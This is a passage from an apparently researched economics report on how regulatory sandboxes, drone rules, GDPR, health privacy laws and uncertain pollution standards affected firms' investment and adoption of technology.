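The sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 at the matched firms, and were more likely to raise capital in a given quarter (17% compared with 13%). But they already averaged 19 employees before they entered, and Hellmann and colleagues found no significant increase in size or fundraising afterwards. They concluded that the sandbox did more to select strong firms than to strengthen them.

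They think a difference in method explains part of the disagreement. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. In such a model, the main estimate can describe one kind of firm, such as a very young one outside London, instead of the average firm. Hellmann and colleagues adjusted for age and location but estimated a single effect for all firms. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cornelli and colleagues also found a rise in funding when they tracked it quarter by quarter without letting the effect vary by type of firm.

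Timing probably matters too. Cornelli and colleagues found that the rise was strongest in the first few quarters after entry and disappeared after about two years. Hellmann and colleagues averaged over as much as three years, which would dilute a short burst of fundraising. If the gains fade within two years, the sandbox may mostly help firms raise money sooner, rather than give them the "structural advantage" that The Global City describes in *When regulation enables innovation*, an article promoting London's financial sector.

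The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimated the change in a firm's quarterly chance of raising capital, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. With only 38 pairs of firms, Hellmann and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. When they compared sandbox firms only with one another, they found weak signs that firms hired more staff after entering the sandbox.

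Cornelli and colleagues' results suggest that the mark of approval matters. Much of the money arrived within two quarters of entry, when many firms would still have been testing their products or had just finished. Young and small firms gained most, and the number of first-time investors rose. Investors know least about a firm in these cases, so they would value the FCA's judgement most.

They also found some evidence that the advice helped, because firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance. Such executives would have less need for a case officer to explain the rules. But they might also find it easier to win over investors, so the FCA's approval would add less. Neither group of researchers compared firms that received waivers with firms that didn't, so their results can't show how much the waivers helped.

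A later version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), adds that firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents after entering the sandbox. Neither result measures how many people used the firms' products.

### What other firms gained

A sandbox could have some of the effect of a general rule if firms outside it learned from those inside. Hellmann and colleagues tested this by counting high-growth start-ups that never took part. For each firm that entered the sandbox, about 10% more start-ups registered in the same industry two quarters later. A year after entry, about 4% more companies in that industry were raising money. The researchers found no such increases in the year before entry, so it seems unlikely that the FCA was just admitting firms from industries that were already growing quickly.

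This is the best evidence that the sandbox makes the rules clearer. The FCA gives a waiver or a mark of approval to one firm, but rivals can copy any arrangement the FCA has accepted. Hellmann and colleagues give an example from equity crowdfunding, where the public buys small stakes in start-ups. The first regulated platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform could then expect the FCA to accept the same approach. Rivals might also have concluded that the FCA had become generally more lenient, which would attract start-ups without making any rule clearer.

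The 10% figure looks too large to be entirely due to the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues used official industry categories, and more than 40% of the sandbox firms in their data on company size were in computer programming or a broad IT services category. Most software start-ups have nothing to do with finance, so it's hard to see how admitting one firm could raise registrations across the whole category by 10%. The effect also appears in only a few of the quarters they examined.

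The sandbox has helped few firms directly. By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 sandbox applications (27%) and 735 applications to Innovation Pathways, a service that explains the rules without a live test. According to a World Bank report cited in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), sandboxes in general take a lot of staff time and help a chosen few, while advice services can reach far more small firms, and sooner. The FCA has also turned some of its informal steers into general guidance, which gives every firm the answer without an application.

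### From exemptions to a general rule for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first permitted commercial drones case by case, then adopted a general rule that covered only some flights.

| Stage | How a business gets permission | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions, from September 2014 | It petitions the FAA | The pilot must have experience of flying crewed aircraft |
| Part 107, from August 2016 | It needs no individual approval for routine flights | The pilot must pass a knowledge test, and the drone must weigh under 55 pounds and stay within sight |
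| Waivers and other approvals for flights outside Part 107's limits | It applies to the FAA | The FAA sets conditions for each approval |
| Part 108, proposed in August 2025 | The rule would provide a standard route for flights beyond the pilot's sight | The FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026 |

The drone-company executive Gabriel Dobbs complained to Congress that, before 2016, US regulations treated a small drone much like a Boeing 777. His testimony appears in *Opportunity Rising* (2017), the House Committee on Small Business's record of a hearing held a month after the new drone rule, Part 107, took effect. A 2012 law had allowed the FAA to grant exemptions, and the agency granted more than 5,500 in the two years before Part 107.

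More than 5,200 businesses received those exemptions, and over 90% of them had fewer than 10 employees and earned less than $1 million a year. So small firms could get through a case-by-case process, at least if they thought it worth applying. Dobbs said that the conditions were still commercially impractical and that many companies had moved their operations abroad.

Part 107 let businesses make routine drone flights without asking the FAA for permission first. By the day the rule took effect, more than 3,300 people had signed up for the knowledge test. By mid-2018 the FAA had issued more than 100,000 drone pilot certificates. We can't compare the certificates directly with the 5,500 exemptions, because one exemption could cover several pilots at a company, and some certificate holders never fly for business. But the difference is large enough to suggest that commercial use grew quickly.

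It is harder to say why, because Part 107 was both more predictable and more lenient. A business could read the conditions and know whether a flight was legal, and pilots no longer needed experience of flying crewed aircraft. A roofing company might save $3,000 a year by inspecting roofs with a drone, but first have to spend $12,000 training an employee to fly a plane. If the employee stays for three years, the training costs $4,000 a year. The company wouldn't buy a drone even if the FAA guaranteed it an exemption on the day it applied, but it would if the FAA dropped the training requirement.

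A film company that already employed a licensed pilot would have gained mainly from no longer having to petition and wait. Comparing businesses with and without licensed pilots would therefore help separate the effect of a general rule from that of a lenient one.

Drones were also getting cheaper and easier to fly. About a month after Part 107 took effect, the Chinese manufacturer DJI announced a folding camera drone for $999. Many businesses would have bought drones like this under any rule that let them fly.

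There is no reliable forecast to compare the growth with, either. The Mercatus Center's *FAA Projections Reflect Deep Uncertainty about the Effect of Regulations* describes two forecasts for 2020 in a 2016 FAA report, one that Americans would buy 2.7 million commercial drones by then and another that the entire commercial fleet would be about 542,500. The Mercatus Center, which favours light regulation, blames the gap on uncertainty about the FAA's rules. But both forecasts assumed the same limits on flying, so most of the gap must have come from something else, such as different assumptions about demand or how quickly drones wear out.

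Comparing types of flight would at least hold the price of drones roughly constant. After 2016, businesses could make routine flights within the pilot's sight under a general rule, but still needed individual approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight. If cheaper drones had been the only cause of growth, both kinds of flight should have spread. The FAA issued only 1,229 approvals for flights beyond sight in 2020. That suggests the rules held these flights back, but it doesn't show which feature of the rules did so. These flights are riskier, so the FAA requires more evidence of safety as well as an application. They also need more expensive equipment, which would have slowed their growth under any rule.

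### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Delivering parcels or inspecting a long pipeline is impractical if the pilot has to keep the drone in view. Under Part 107, businesses can apply for a waiver of this requirement, and the FAA aims to decide within 90 days. Dobbs called the waiver process a burden on the FAA and on companies, especially small ones.

Even so, approvals for drone flights beyond the operator's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, a nearly 22-fold increase without a new general rule. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports these figures from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA.

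This total is the strongest evidence here that case-by-case permission can reach many users, but according to Commercial UAV News it combines waivers, exemptions and FAA air carrier certificates. A single approval may be a certificate covering thousands of a delivery company's flights or a waiver for one small operator. The FAA could also have increased approvals by making its process more predictable or by asking less of applicants, and the total doesn't show which.

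The figures on actual flights are much less complete. In October 2020 the FAA started a programme called BEYOND to help move drones from waivers to established rules. The Department of Transportation reports that participants made more than 48,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight in the first phase. These flights gave the FAA safety data for its new rule, but the total doesn't show how common such flights were among businesses outside the programme.

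One of BEYOND's goals was to collect data on the social and economic benefits of drone flights, but the inspector general found that the FAA's rulemaking team had decided it no longer needed those data. The June 2025 audit, as described in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, also found that the FAA had assigned some operators to the wrong programme and that its flight count for one operator didn't match the count kept by the organisation leading the tests. Without better data, the FAA can't tell how much adoption its approvals produced or whether that adoption was worthwhile.

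The FAA forecast in 2025 that the US commercial fleet would pass 1 million drones by the end of that year and reach 1.18 million by 2029, growth of less than 5% a year, according to the US Government Accountability Office. However, fleet size may be a poor measure of the effect of a rule on flights beyond the operator's sight, because one delivery drone can replace many van trips.

Congress tried to speed up that rule with deadlines. A 2024 law gave the FAA four months to propose it, but the FAA took almost a year longer, publishing the proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The law then allowed 16 months for the final version, making it due on 7 December 2026. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the rule could make such flights routine in emergency response, inspection and logistics. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December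 that the White House's regulatory review office had been examining the final version since 10 July.

Drone companies had good reason not to rely on official timetables. In 2016 the FAA said it would propose a rule for flights over people by the end of the year, but the final rule did not take effect until April 2021. Bernanke's theory predicts that firms will hold back under such uncertainty, but the growth in approvals up to 2023 shows that many went ahead, perhaps because their drones were cheap or a waiver let them start small. The growth doesn't show how many would have bought larger fleets if they had known the final rule.

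One unsettled detail could affect which equipment a company buys. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on that provision. If the FAA drops it, drones may need sensors that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. A delivery company that bought hundreds of drones before the final rule might then have to refit them, so delivery companies have reason to keep their fleets small and continue flying under their existing approvals.

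## Data protection law

The EU adopted its main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and applied it to almost every firm in Europe on a single day, 25 May 2018. The text has barely changed since, while regulators and courts have gradually explained what it means. This gives researchers a chance to see whether a strict law costs firms less once they understand it.

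### Strict duties and vague ones

The GDPR covers organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including organisations based elsewhere. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name or an email address. Employees' records count, so even a firm that sells only to other firms has to comply.

Some of the duties are demanding but easy to state. A firm needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent. It must keep records of how it uses the data, report serious breaches to the regulator within 72 hours and normally answer within a month when people ask to see or delete their data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

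Other duties are vague. Article 25 requires firms to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect data, considering the state of the art, the cost and the risks. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues point out in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that the law doesn't specify those measures. Penalties are hard to predict too. Among 1,730 published fines they collected, a quarter were under €2,000 and the largest was €1.2 billion.

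The GDPR made the law more uniform, because it replaced a 1995 directive that each country had written into its own law differently. But the national authorities that enforce it have different budgets and attitudes.

Many firms didn't use the two years' notice they had to prepare for the GDPR. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) cites a late-2017 survey of German firms in knowledge-intensive services. Only 37% aimed to comply fully by the deadline, and 21% didn't expect to deal with the law at all by then.

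If doubt about the law held firms back, the law's effects should have shrunk as guidance and court rulings built up, whereas effects caused by the burden of complying should have lasted. Either pattern could also have other causes.

| Why a firm might hold back | What happens to the effect over time |
|---|---|
| It doubts what the law means, and guidance later settles the question | Shrinks |
| It has to pay once to redesign its systems | Shrinks |
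| It fears large fines, then sees that they are rare | Shrinks |
| It has to pay every year to comply | Lasts |
| It doubts what the law means, and guidance never settles the question | Lasts |

### Effects that shrank

Websites recovered fastest. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading sites and the outside companies that supply them with technology, such as advertising tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. The overall fall had disappeared by the end of 2018, but sites still made less use of the advertising suppliers that regulators examined most closely.

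Seven months is a short time for case law to build up. Websites may instead have cut back in case regulators acted quickly, then relaxed where they saw little enforcement. If so, they were responding to lenient enforcement rather than to a clearer law. But advertising relies heavily on personal data, so complying may simply cost more there.

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital investment in technology start-ups in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The effects were larger in the first six months, but some lasted into 2019.

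This comparison may exaggerate the loss. If an investor moved one deal from Berlin to Boston, the EU would lose a deal and the United States would gain one, so the gap would grow by two. A comparison with countries outside the EU and the United States also showed a large fall, so such moves are less likely to explain most of the result.

Investors reacted much less between the law's adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018, according to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the research. This is some evidence against the theory that investors wait for uncertainty to clear, since nobody had yet seen the law enforced. But many investors may not have been paying attention, as Google searches for "GDPR" rose only slightly until the law was about to apply.

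A better way to separate the effect of legal uncertainty from that of compliance burden is to compare investors who know the same law to different degrees. A German start-up has the same legal duties whether its money comes from Munich or New York, but the Munich investor probably knows more about how German regulators behave. Jia and colleagues found that investment fell more the further the investor was from the start-up.

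| Where the investor was based | Fall in number of deals | Fall in money per deal |
|---|---|---|
| The same EU country as the start-up | 12.1% | 28.1% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |

If the legal duties had been the only problem, we would expect these falls to be similar. But the number of deals fell by 10 points more for foreign investors than for domestic ones. That difference is nearly half of the total fall for foreign investors, and it could be a rough measure of the effect of unfamiliarity with the law. The 12.1% fall for domestic investors would then reflect the burden of the legal duties, plus any doubts those investors had. However, as Jia and colleagues note, domestic investors may have had fewer good alternatives. An American fund that dislikes the GDPR can easily invest at home.

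Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They measured how funding for data-reliant industries changed relative to other industries in Europe, then subtracted the same relative change in the United States. This removes the effect of any general boom in American venture capital. By this measure, funding rounds with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-reliant industries.

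An earlier version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that US investors made more use of joint deals, particularly ones led by EU-based investors, and that this offset part of the decline. A local partner can help an investor who doesn't understand the local rules, but doesn't reduce a start-up's duties. This is therefore further evidence that uncertainty about the rules contributed to the decline.

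### Effects that lasted

Demirer and colleagues measured the use of cloud computing, which is closer to adoption. They compared about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of US firms, all customers of one large cloud provider. The EU firms stored 12.9% less data than the US firms in the first year of the GDPR and 25.7% less in the second. (These are logarithmic estimates, and the second converts to about 23%.) The same gap would also appear if the EU firms had deleted nothing and their data had just grown more slowly.

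A widening gap in storage doesn't necessarily mean that the law's effect was growing, because stored data accumulates. Suppose a US firm and an EU firm each start with 100 units of data. The US firm adds 5 units a month, while the EU firm adds 3 a month in the first year and 4 in the second. The EU firm stores 15% less than the US firm after one year and 16% less after two, even though its monthly shortfall fell from 2 units to 1.

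Computing time doesn't accumulate in this way, yet its gap also nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 15.4%. So the effect showed no sign of fading by March 2020, when the main analysis ends. Over the next three quarters the gaps began to level off, but the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make that period hard to interpret.

Firms behaved as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive. The model behind that figure infers the cost from what firms did, so the figure includes costs that firms only feared. A firm that stores less data because it can't tell what Article 25 requires would look the same in the model as a firm that pays for better security.

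Some signs suggest that inexperience mattered. Manufacturers cut their data storage by 40% in the second year, compared with 25% for software firms. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have had less sophisticated data systems and complied by using less data, though data may also be less essential to them. The estimated cost increase was smaller for large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers. But fixed costs are a smaller share of a large firm's spending even when the law is clear. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found a similar pattern in profits, which fell almost twice as much at small technology companies as at the average exposed firm and hardly changed at large ones.

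Demirer and colleagues also compared countries by how strict firms thought their data protection regulators were. In the second year, firms in the stricter countries cut their data by a further 6.3 percentage points. We would expect this if the burden mattered, but the difference could be due to chance, and the measure of strictness relies on a 2008 survey.

Doubt may also have lasted because guidance did little to remove it. Meyers and de Streel write that EU regulators' guidance is often complex and overcautious, and that it tends to address one subject, such as data protection, while ignoring other laws that cover the same product. A firm could read all the guidance on the GDPR and still not know how to reconcile the GDPR's requirements with its other legal duties.

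Even a large and lasting change in how firms use data can have a small effect on their finances. Total production costs rose by an estimated 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for other service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, because firms spend little on data compared with wages and equipment. Across the EU, the increase still totals about €18 billion a year. The estimate excludes costs that don't vary with output, such as a data protection officer's salary, and any products firms decided not to develop.

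Drug research may have suffered more, because it depends on patients' records. A working paper by Kang and Kao, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that after the GDPR took effect, the drug companies most exposed to it ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug works. Such research usually compares companies that relied heavily on EU trial sites before the law with companies that did not, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025). The companies that had relied heavily on EU sites started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites.

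*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) followed the world's biggest corporate spenders on pharmaceutical and biotech research from 2013 to 2023, as different countries introduced strict privacy laws. By the fourth year after a law took effect, affected firms had cut research spending by about 39%. That is a suspiciously large effect for rules on personal data, since much drug research takes place in laboratories. The pandemic also changed drug research enormously in those years and affected some companies far more than others.

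If these effects are real, they didn't fade as firms gained experience. Here, too, a lasting effect could reflect the burden of the rules, uncertainty about what they require, or both. Uncertainty could last because EU countries can add their own conditions for using health and genetic data, so a company running a trial in five countries may still have to work out five sets of rules.

### Apps and new products

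*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47%.

The first of these results is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was clearing out old apps at the same time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it later removed those that didn't. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much as it had before.

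The fall in new apps is more convincing, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps had also fallen by about half on Apple's store by late 2018. The fall also began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, as expected if developers planned ahead. But the GDPR covered app makers worldwide if they had European users, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the fall may instead reflect a maturing app market.

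The number of new apps had not recovered by the end of 2019. Janßen and colleagues attribute this entirely to the burden the law placed on developers. They argue that it made apps more expensive to develop and less profitable to run, so developers needed to expect more users before launching one. Their survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 gives this explanation some support. When asked about the difficulties of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% extra costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

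Reading legal advice is an administrative burden, so a developer who was confused by the law could have chosen all three answers. The answers therefore don't show that burden was more than twice as important as doubt. One developer reported removing several small apps to reduce risk, blaming an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey took place 17 months after the law took effect, and 36% still didn't know the details, which suggests that doubt cleared slowly, at least among small developers.

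The French labour rules discussed earlier seemed to deter only minor inventions, but the GDPR may have prevented popular apps as well as obscure ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues think this is because developers can't tell which apps will succeed, so some give up on apps that would have done well.

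Blind and colleagues found a similar shift away from more original products in other industries. They used yearly surveys of 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms that said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar firms that reported no effect. Among affected firms, the share of sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percentage points, or nearly a third, to about 2.0%. The share from products new only to the firm, which often resemble a rival's, rose by 1.8 points.

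The firms had to review all the data they held. Blind and colleagues think this review showed firms ways to improve existing products but left less money and staff for entirely new ones. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may explain part of the shift. Both explanations fit the finding that the loss of original products was concentrated in firms with fewer than 20 employees, with no detectable loss in firms with 100 or more.

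The timing doesn't settle the matter. Blind and colleagues found no effect when they assumed that firms began reacting in 2016, but they estimated only an average effect for 2018 to 2020, so we can't see whether it faded. They also relied on managers to say whether the law had affected their firms. A manager whose new product had failed might have been more likely to blame the GDPR, which would make the law look more harmful than it was.

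### Court rulings on data transfers

The rules for sending personal data from the EU to the United States have changed repeatedly, though the GDPR's text has been stable. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, under which American companies could receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. The judges were concerned that US intelligence agencies could get access to the data. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, started in 2016, and the court struck it down in July 2020. A third arrangement followed in July 2023, and a lower EU court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

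Both rulings still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. After the 2020 ruling, however, companies using those terms had to judge for themselves whether the receiving country's laws protected the data well enough. Even with good lawyers, Meta got this wrong, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States.

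These rulings unsettled the law, but they also made it stricter by removing an easy way to comply. Either change would discourage transfers, so if trade or investment fell after a ruling, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

We can use the studies of the GDPR to check roughly whether the 2015 ruling had a large effect. Jia and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between venture funding trends in the EU and the United States before April 2016, a period that includes the six months after the ruling. Blind and colleagues found no significant difference in any year before 2018 between German firms that later reported an effect from data protection rules and those that did not. So losing Safe Harbour doesn't seem to have hurt start-up funding or innovation in Germany much. But most of these firms may not have depended on Safe Harbour, and neither study measured trade in digital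 services, where we would expect the largest effect.

The 2020 ruling is harder to study because it came during the pandemic, when companies everywhere were moving their work online. Demirer and colleagues don't resolve this problem, since their main analysis ends before the ruling. They also left out companies that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, which are the most likely to send data across it.

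### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. Some changes would mainly make the law more lenient. Firms would have to tell regulators only about breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. Other changes would mainly make the law more predictable. For example, a single EU-wide list of the activities that require a formal risk assessment would replace separate national lists.

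The most disputed change would make the law both clearer and more lenient. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person concerned. The Commission presents this as a clarification based on court rulings, while privacy groups say it would narrow the law. Both could be right, since a firm that is unsure whether the GDPR covers its coded customer records would get an answer, which would often be no.

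In September 2026 Meyers and de Streel reported that the European Parliament and national governments were closely scrutinizing the EU's simplification proposals, and that many Europeans suspected the changes would mostly help American technology companies. If the EU adopts the whole package at once, researchers will have trouble separating the effects of clarity from those of leniency. Researchers would learn more if the common list of risky activities came into force a year before the lighter rules on breaches.

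### Health records in the United States

American states have passed different medical privacy laws at different times, so researchers can compare hospitals under different rules. They can also measure adoption directly by counting the hospitals that use electronic records.

*Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) found that state laws restricting hospitals' release of patient information reduced the adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. Much of the value of these records comes from exchanging them with other hospitals. In states without such laws, a hospital was more likely to adopt electronic records if its neighbours had, but this influence largely disappeared where the laws applied.

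The delay had serious consequences. Miller and Tucker later found that a 10% increase in the adoption of electronic records could prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births (summarised in Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*).

In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) seem to have found more adoption under stricter privacy rules. They studied health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals and doctors share records. Among states that offered incentives to set up exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent had a net increase in working exchanges.

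The two results are compatible. Adjerid and colleagues also found that privacy laws without incentives tended to reduce the number of exchanges, much as Miller and Tucker would predict. The laws also differed. A restriction on releasing information can remove the main reason to buy a records system, while a consent rule gives hospitals a lawful way to share it.

Suppose a records system costs a hospital $10 million, saves it $8 million in its own wards and would be worth another $4 million if the hospital could exchange records with its neighbours. With the exchange, the hospital would gain $2 million by buying the system. A law that prevents the exchange would turn that gain into a $2 million loss, however clearly the law is written. Under a rule that requires patients' consent, the exchange would still be worth about $3 million if three quarters of them agreed, and the hospital would gain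 about $1 million, less the cost of asking.

That explains why a consent rule does less harm than a restriction, but not why it would help. Trust is a likely reason, since exchanges in the states that combined consent with incentives reported less concern about privacy than exchanges elsewhere. If patients and doctors would otherwise have refused to take part, a strict rule could have made an exchange worth building. A consent rule may also have settled doubts about when sharing was legal, but the study didn't measure how well hospitals understood the law. The states that passed both kinds of law may have been the most committed to building exchanges, in which case some of the increase would have happened without the consent rule.

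## Pollution limits for power plants

Firms knew the GDPR would apply but often couldn't tell what it required. By contrast, owners of coal-fired power plants knew what two US air pollution rules would require and when, but not whether the courts would uphold them. Both rules pushed owners to install pollution controls, so if strict rules work best when firms are sure of them, the lawsuits should have slowed installation.

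### The mercury standards

The EPA completed the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012. They limit coal plants' emissions of mercury, arsenic and other substances that cause cancer and birth defects. Owners had to comply by 2015, although the EPA let many of them wait until 2016. The agency expected compliance to cost $9.6 billion.

Plant owners had reason to think the EPA's mercury standards might not last. A court had struck down the agency's previous mercury rule in 2008, and several states sued to stop the new one. In 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify the standards better but left them in force in the meantime, so owners still had to comply.

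*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2025) studied how owners behaved while the outcome was in doubt. It covered companies that sell power at market prices, because regulated utilities face different incentives. A plant may have several generators, and each year the owner of a generator without pollution controls could install them, close the generator, or keep running it and wait. Installing controls and closing are both expensive and hard to reverse. In the paper's model, a generator still without controls when enforcement begins has to close.

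Some states already had their own mercury standards. Legislators had written some into law, and state agencies had developed others with the power companies, so the standards faced few serious court challenges. Generators in those states show what owners do when they are fairly sure a rule will apply.

| | State standards | Federal standards |
|---|---|---|
| Generators studied | 93 | 217 |
| Generators fitted with controls in the four years before enforcement | 30 | 14 |
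| Generators closed in those years | 5 | 69 |
| Estimated cost of fitting controls to one generator | $312 million | $883 million |

The table can't show how much uncertainty about the rules mattered. The federal standards were stricter than some of the state ones, and by the time they arrived, cheap natural gas had eliminated much of the profit in coal. Either difference could explain why so many owners closed their generators instead of installing pollution controls.

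### Inferring what owners believed

To separate these causes, Gowrisankaran and colleagues modeled the owners' decisions and used their actions to infer what they had expected.

1. They used hourly records of output, electricity prices and fuel costs to estimate the profit each generator would make under different conditions, such as cheap or expensive gas.
2. They assumed that owners under state standards were certain the rules would apply. Those owners' choices helped reveal what it costs to close a generator or fit controls.
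3. For each year from 2012 to 2015, they found the chance of enforcement that best explained the choices of owners facing the federal standards. If those owners held back more than their costs and profits would explain, the model puts it down to doubt.

The model also accounts for competition. When one generator closes, the others in its market earn more, so an owner may install pollution controls early to show rivals that it plans to stay.

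The researchers estimated that owners saw enforcement as practically certain in 2012. The perceived chance fell to 74% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then returned to almost 100% in 2015. Announced closures fit the high estimate for 2012. At the start of that year, owners reported new plans to retire 8.6% of the generators facing the federal standards by 2015, compared with 1.4% of those under state standards.

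The 43% estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8% to 78%. When the researchers assumed that federal controls cost the same as state ones, the estimate for 2014 fell to 30%. The model also doesn't separately account for nationwide shocks in particular years, so anything else that made owners hold back in 2013 and 2014 could look like doubt about the standards. But the perceived chance was lowest in the year the Supreme Court took the case, as we would expect if owners were following it.

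### The effect of an earlier decision

Gowrisankaran and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned the outcome sooner. They gave the standards a 79% chance of taking effect in 2016, the average of their four yearly estimates. Owners learn the outcome in 2016 in one version and in 2012 in the other. The standards are equally strict and equally likely to survive in both, so the comparison isolates the effect of resolving the uncertainty earlier, which court challenges rarely allow.

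| | Owners learn in 2016 | Owners learn in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Generators fitted with controls | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Generators still open in 2016 | 127.2 | 131.4 |
| Total profits, 2012 to 2041 | $65.96 billion | $67.35 billion |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions, 2012 to 2041 | 794 million pounds | 846 million pounds |

(The totals for profits and emissions give less weight to later years.)

Learning early raises profits by $1.39 billion, almost entirely because owners spend less on controls and closures. That is about $7.6 million for each of the 183 generators open in 2012, less than half of its average annual profit.

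Pollution also rises, by 6.6%. The researchers tracked sulphur dioxide because it accounts for most of the health benefits the EPA expected from the standards. Using the EPA's values, they put the cost of the extra pollution at $652 million to $1.776 billion. Taking profits and pollution together, society could gain about $740 million from an early decision or lose about $390 million.

Resolving regulatory uncertainty early doesn't speed up the adoption of pollution controls in this model. Slightly fewer generators install them, and more stay open without them.

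### Why closures change the result

Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain the rise in pollution with an example. Suppose a generator will need controls costing $200 million if a court upholds a rule, which has an even chance of happening. Before the court decides, the owner has to choose whether to close the generator. If it stays open, its expected bill for controls is $100 million.

The owner of a generator that would otherwise earn $150 million over its remaining life keeps it open, because they still expect to make $50 million. An owner whose generator would otherwise earn only $50 million expects to lose $50 million and closes it. If the court ruled first, each owner would close their generator only if the court upheld the rule.

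| What the generator would earn without the rule | Chance of closure if the owner has to decide first | Chance of closure if the court rules first |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 50% |
| $150 million | 0% | 50% |
| $250 million | 0% | 0% |

An early ruling saves some of the weakest generators and closes some of the middling ones. In this example, it reduces closures overall if more generators would earn under $100 million than between $100 million and $200 million. By 2012, cheap gas had left many coal generators among the weakest. Some closed because of uncertainty about the ruling when they might have survived an early one, and their closures reduced pollution.

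The result reverses if most generators are profitable enough that they are unlikely to close. Few would then close because of uncertainty about the standards alone, but an early ruling upholding the standards would lead some moderately profitable ones to close. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that resolving the uncertainty early would have reduced pollution in that case.

The simulation compares early and late decisions on whether to enforce the standards. It does not show that leaving a strict rule in doubt produces cleaner air than guaranteeing it. With an early decision, there is a 21% chance that owners learn the standards won't be enforced, which leaves them no reason to fit controls or close because of the standards. A guarantee of enforcement would remove that possibility. In the example, both the $50 million generator and the $150 million one would close under a guarantee, whereas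 only the first closes under doubt.

Costs mattered more than timing in the same model. When the researchers simulated the government paying the full cost of closing generators, which they put at $327 million each, pollution fell by 27%. That would be a far larger intervention than an earlier court decision, because it would transfer tens of billions of dollars to the owners. It would also reduce the number of generators fitted with pollution controls by a third, because some owners would close their generators instead.

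### The challenge to the Clean Air Interstate Rule

An earlier lawsuit allows a more direct comparison because plants faced different amounts of doubt about the same rule. In 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered 28 eastern states. Coal plants already needed a tradable permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From 2010, plants covered by the new rule would generally need two permits per ton.

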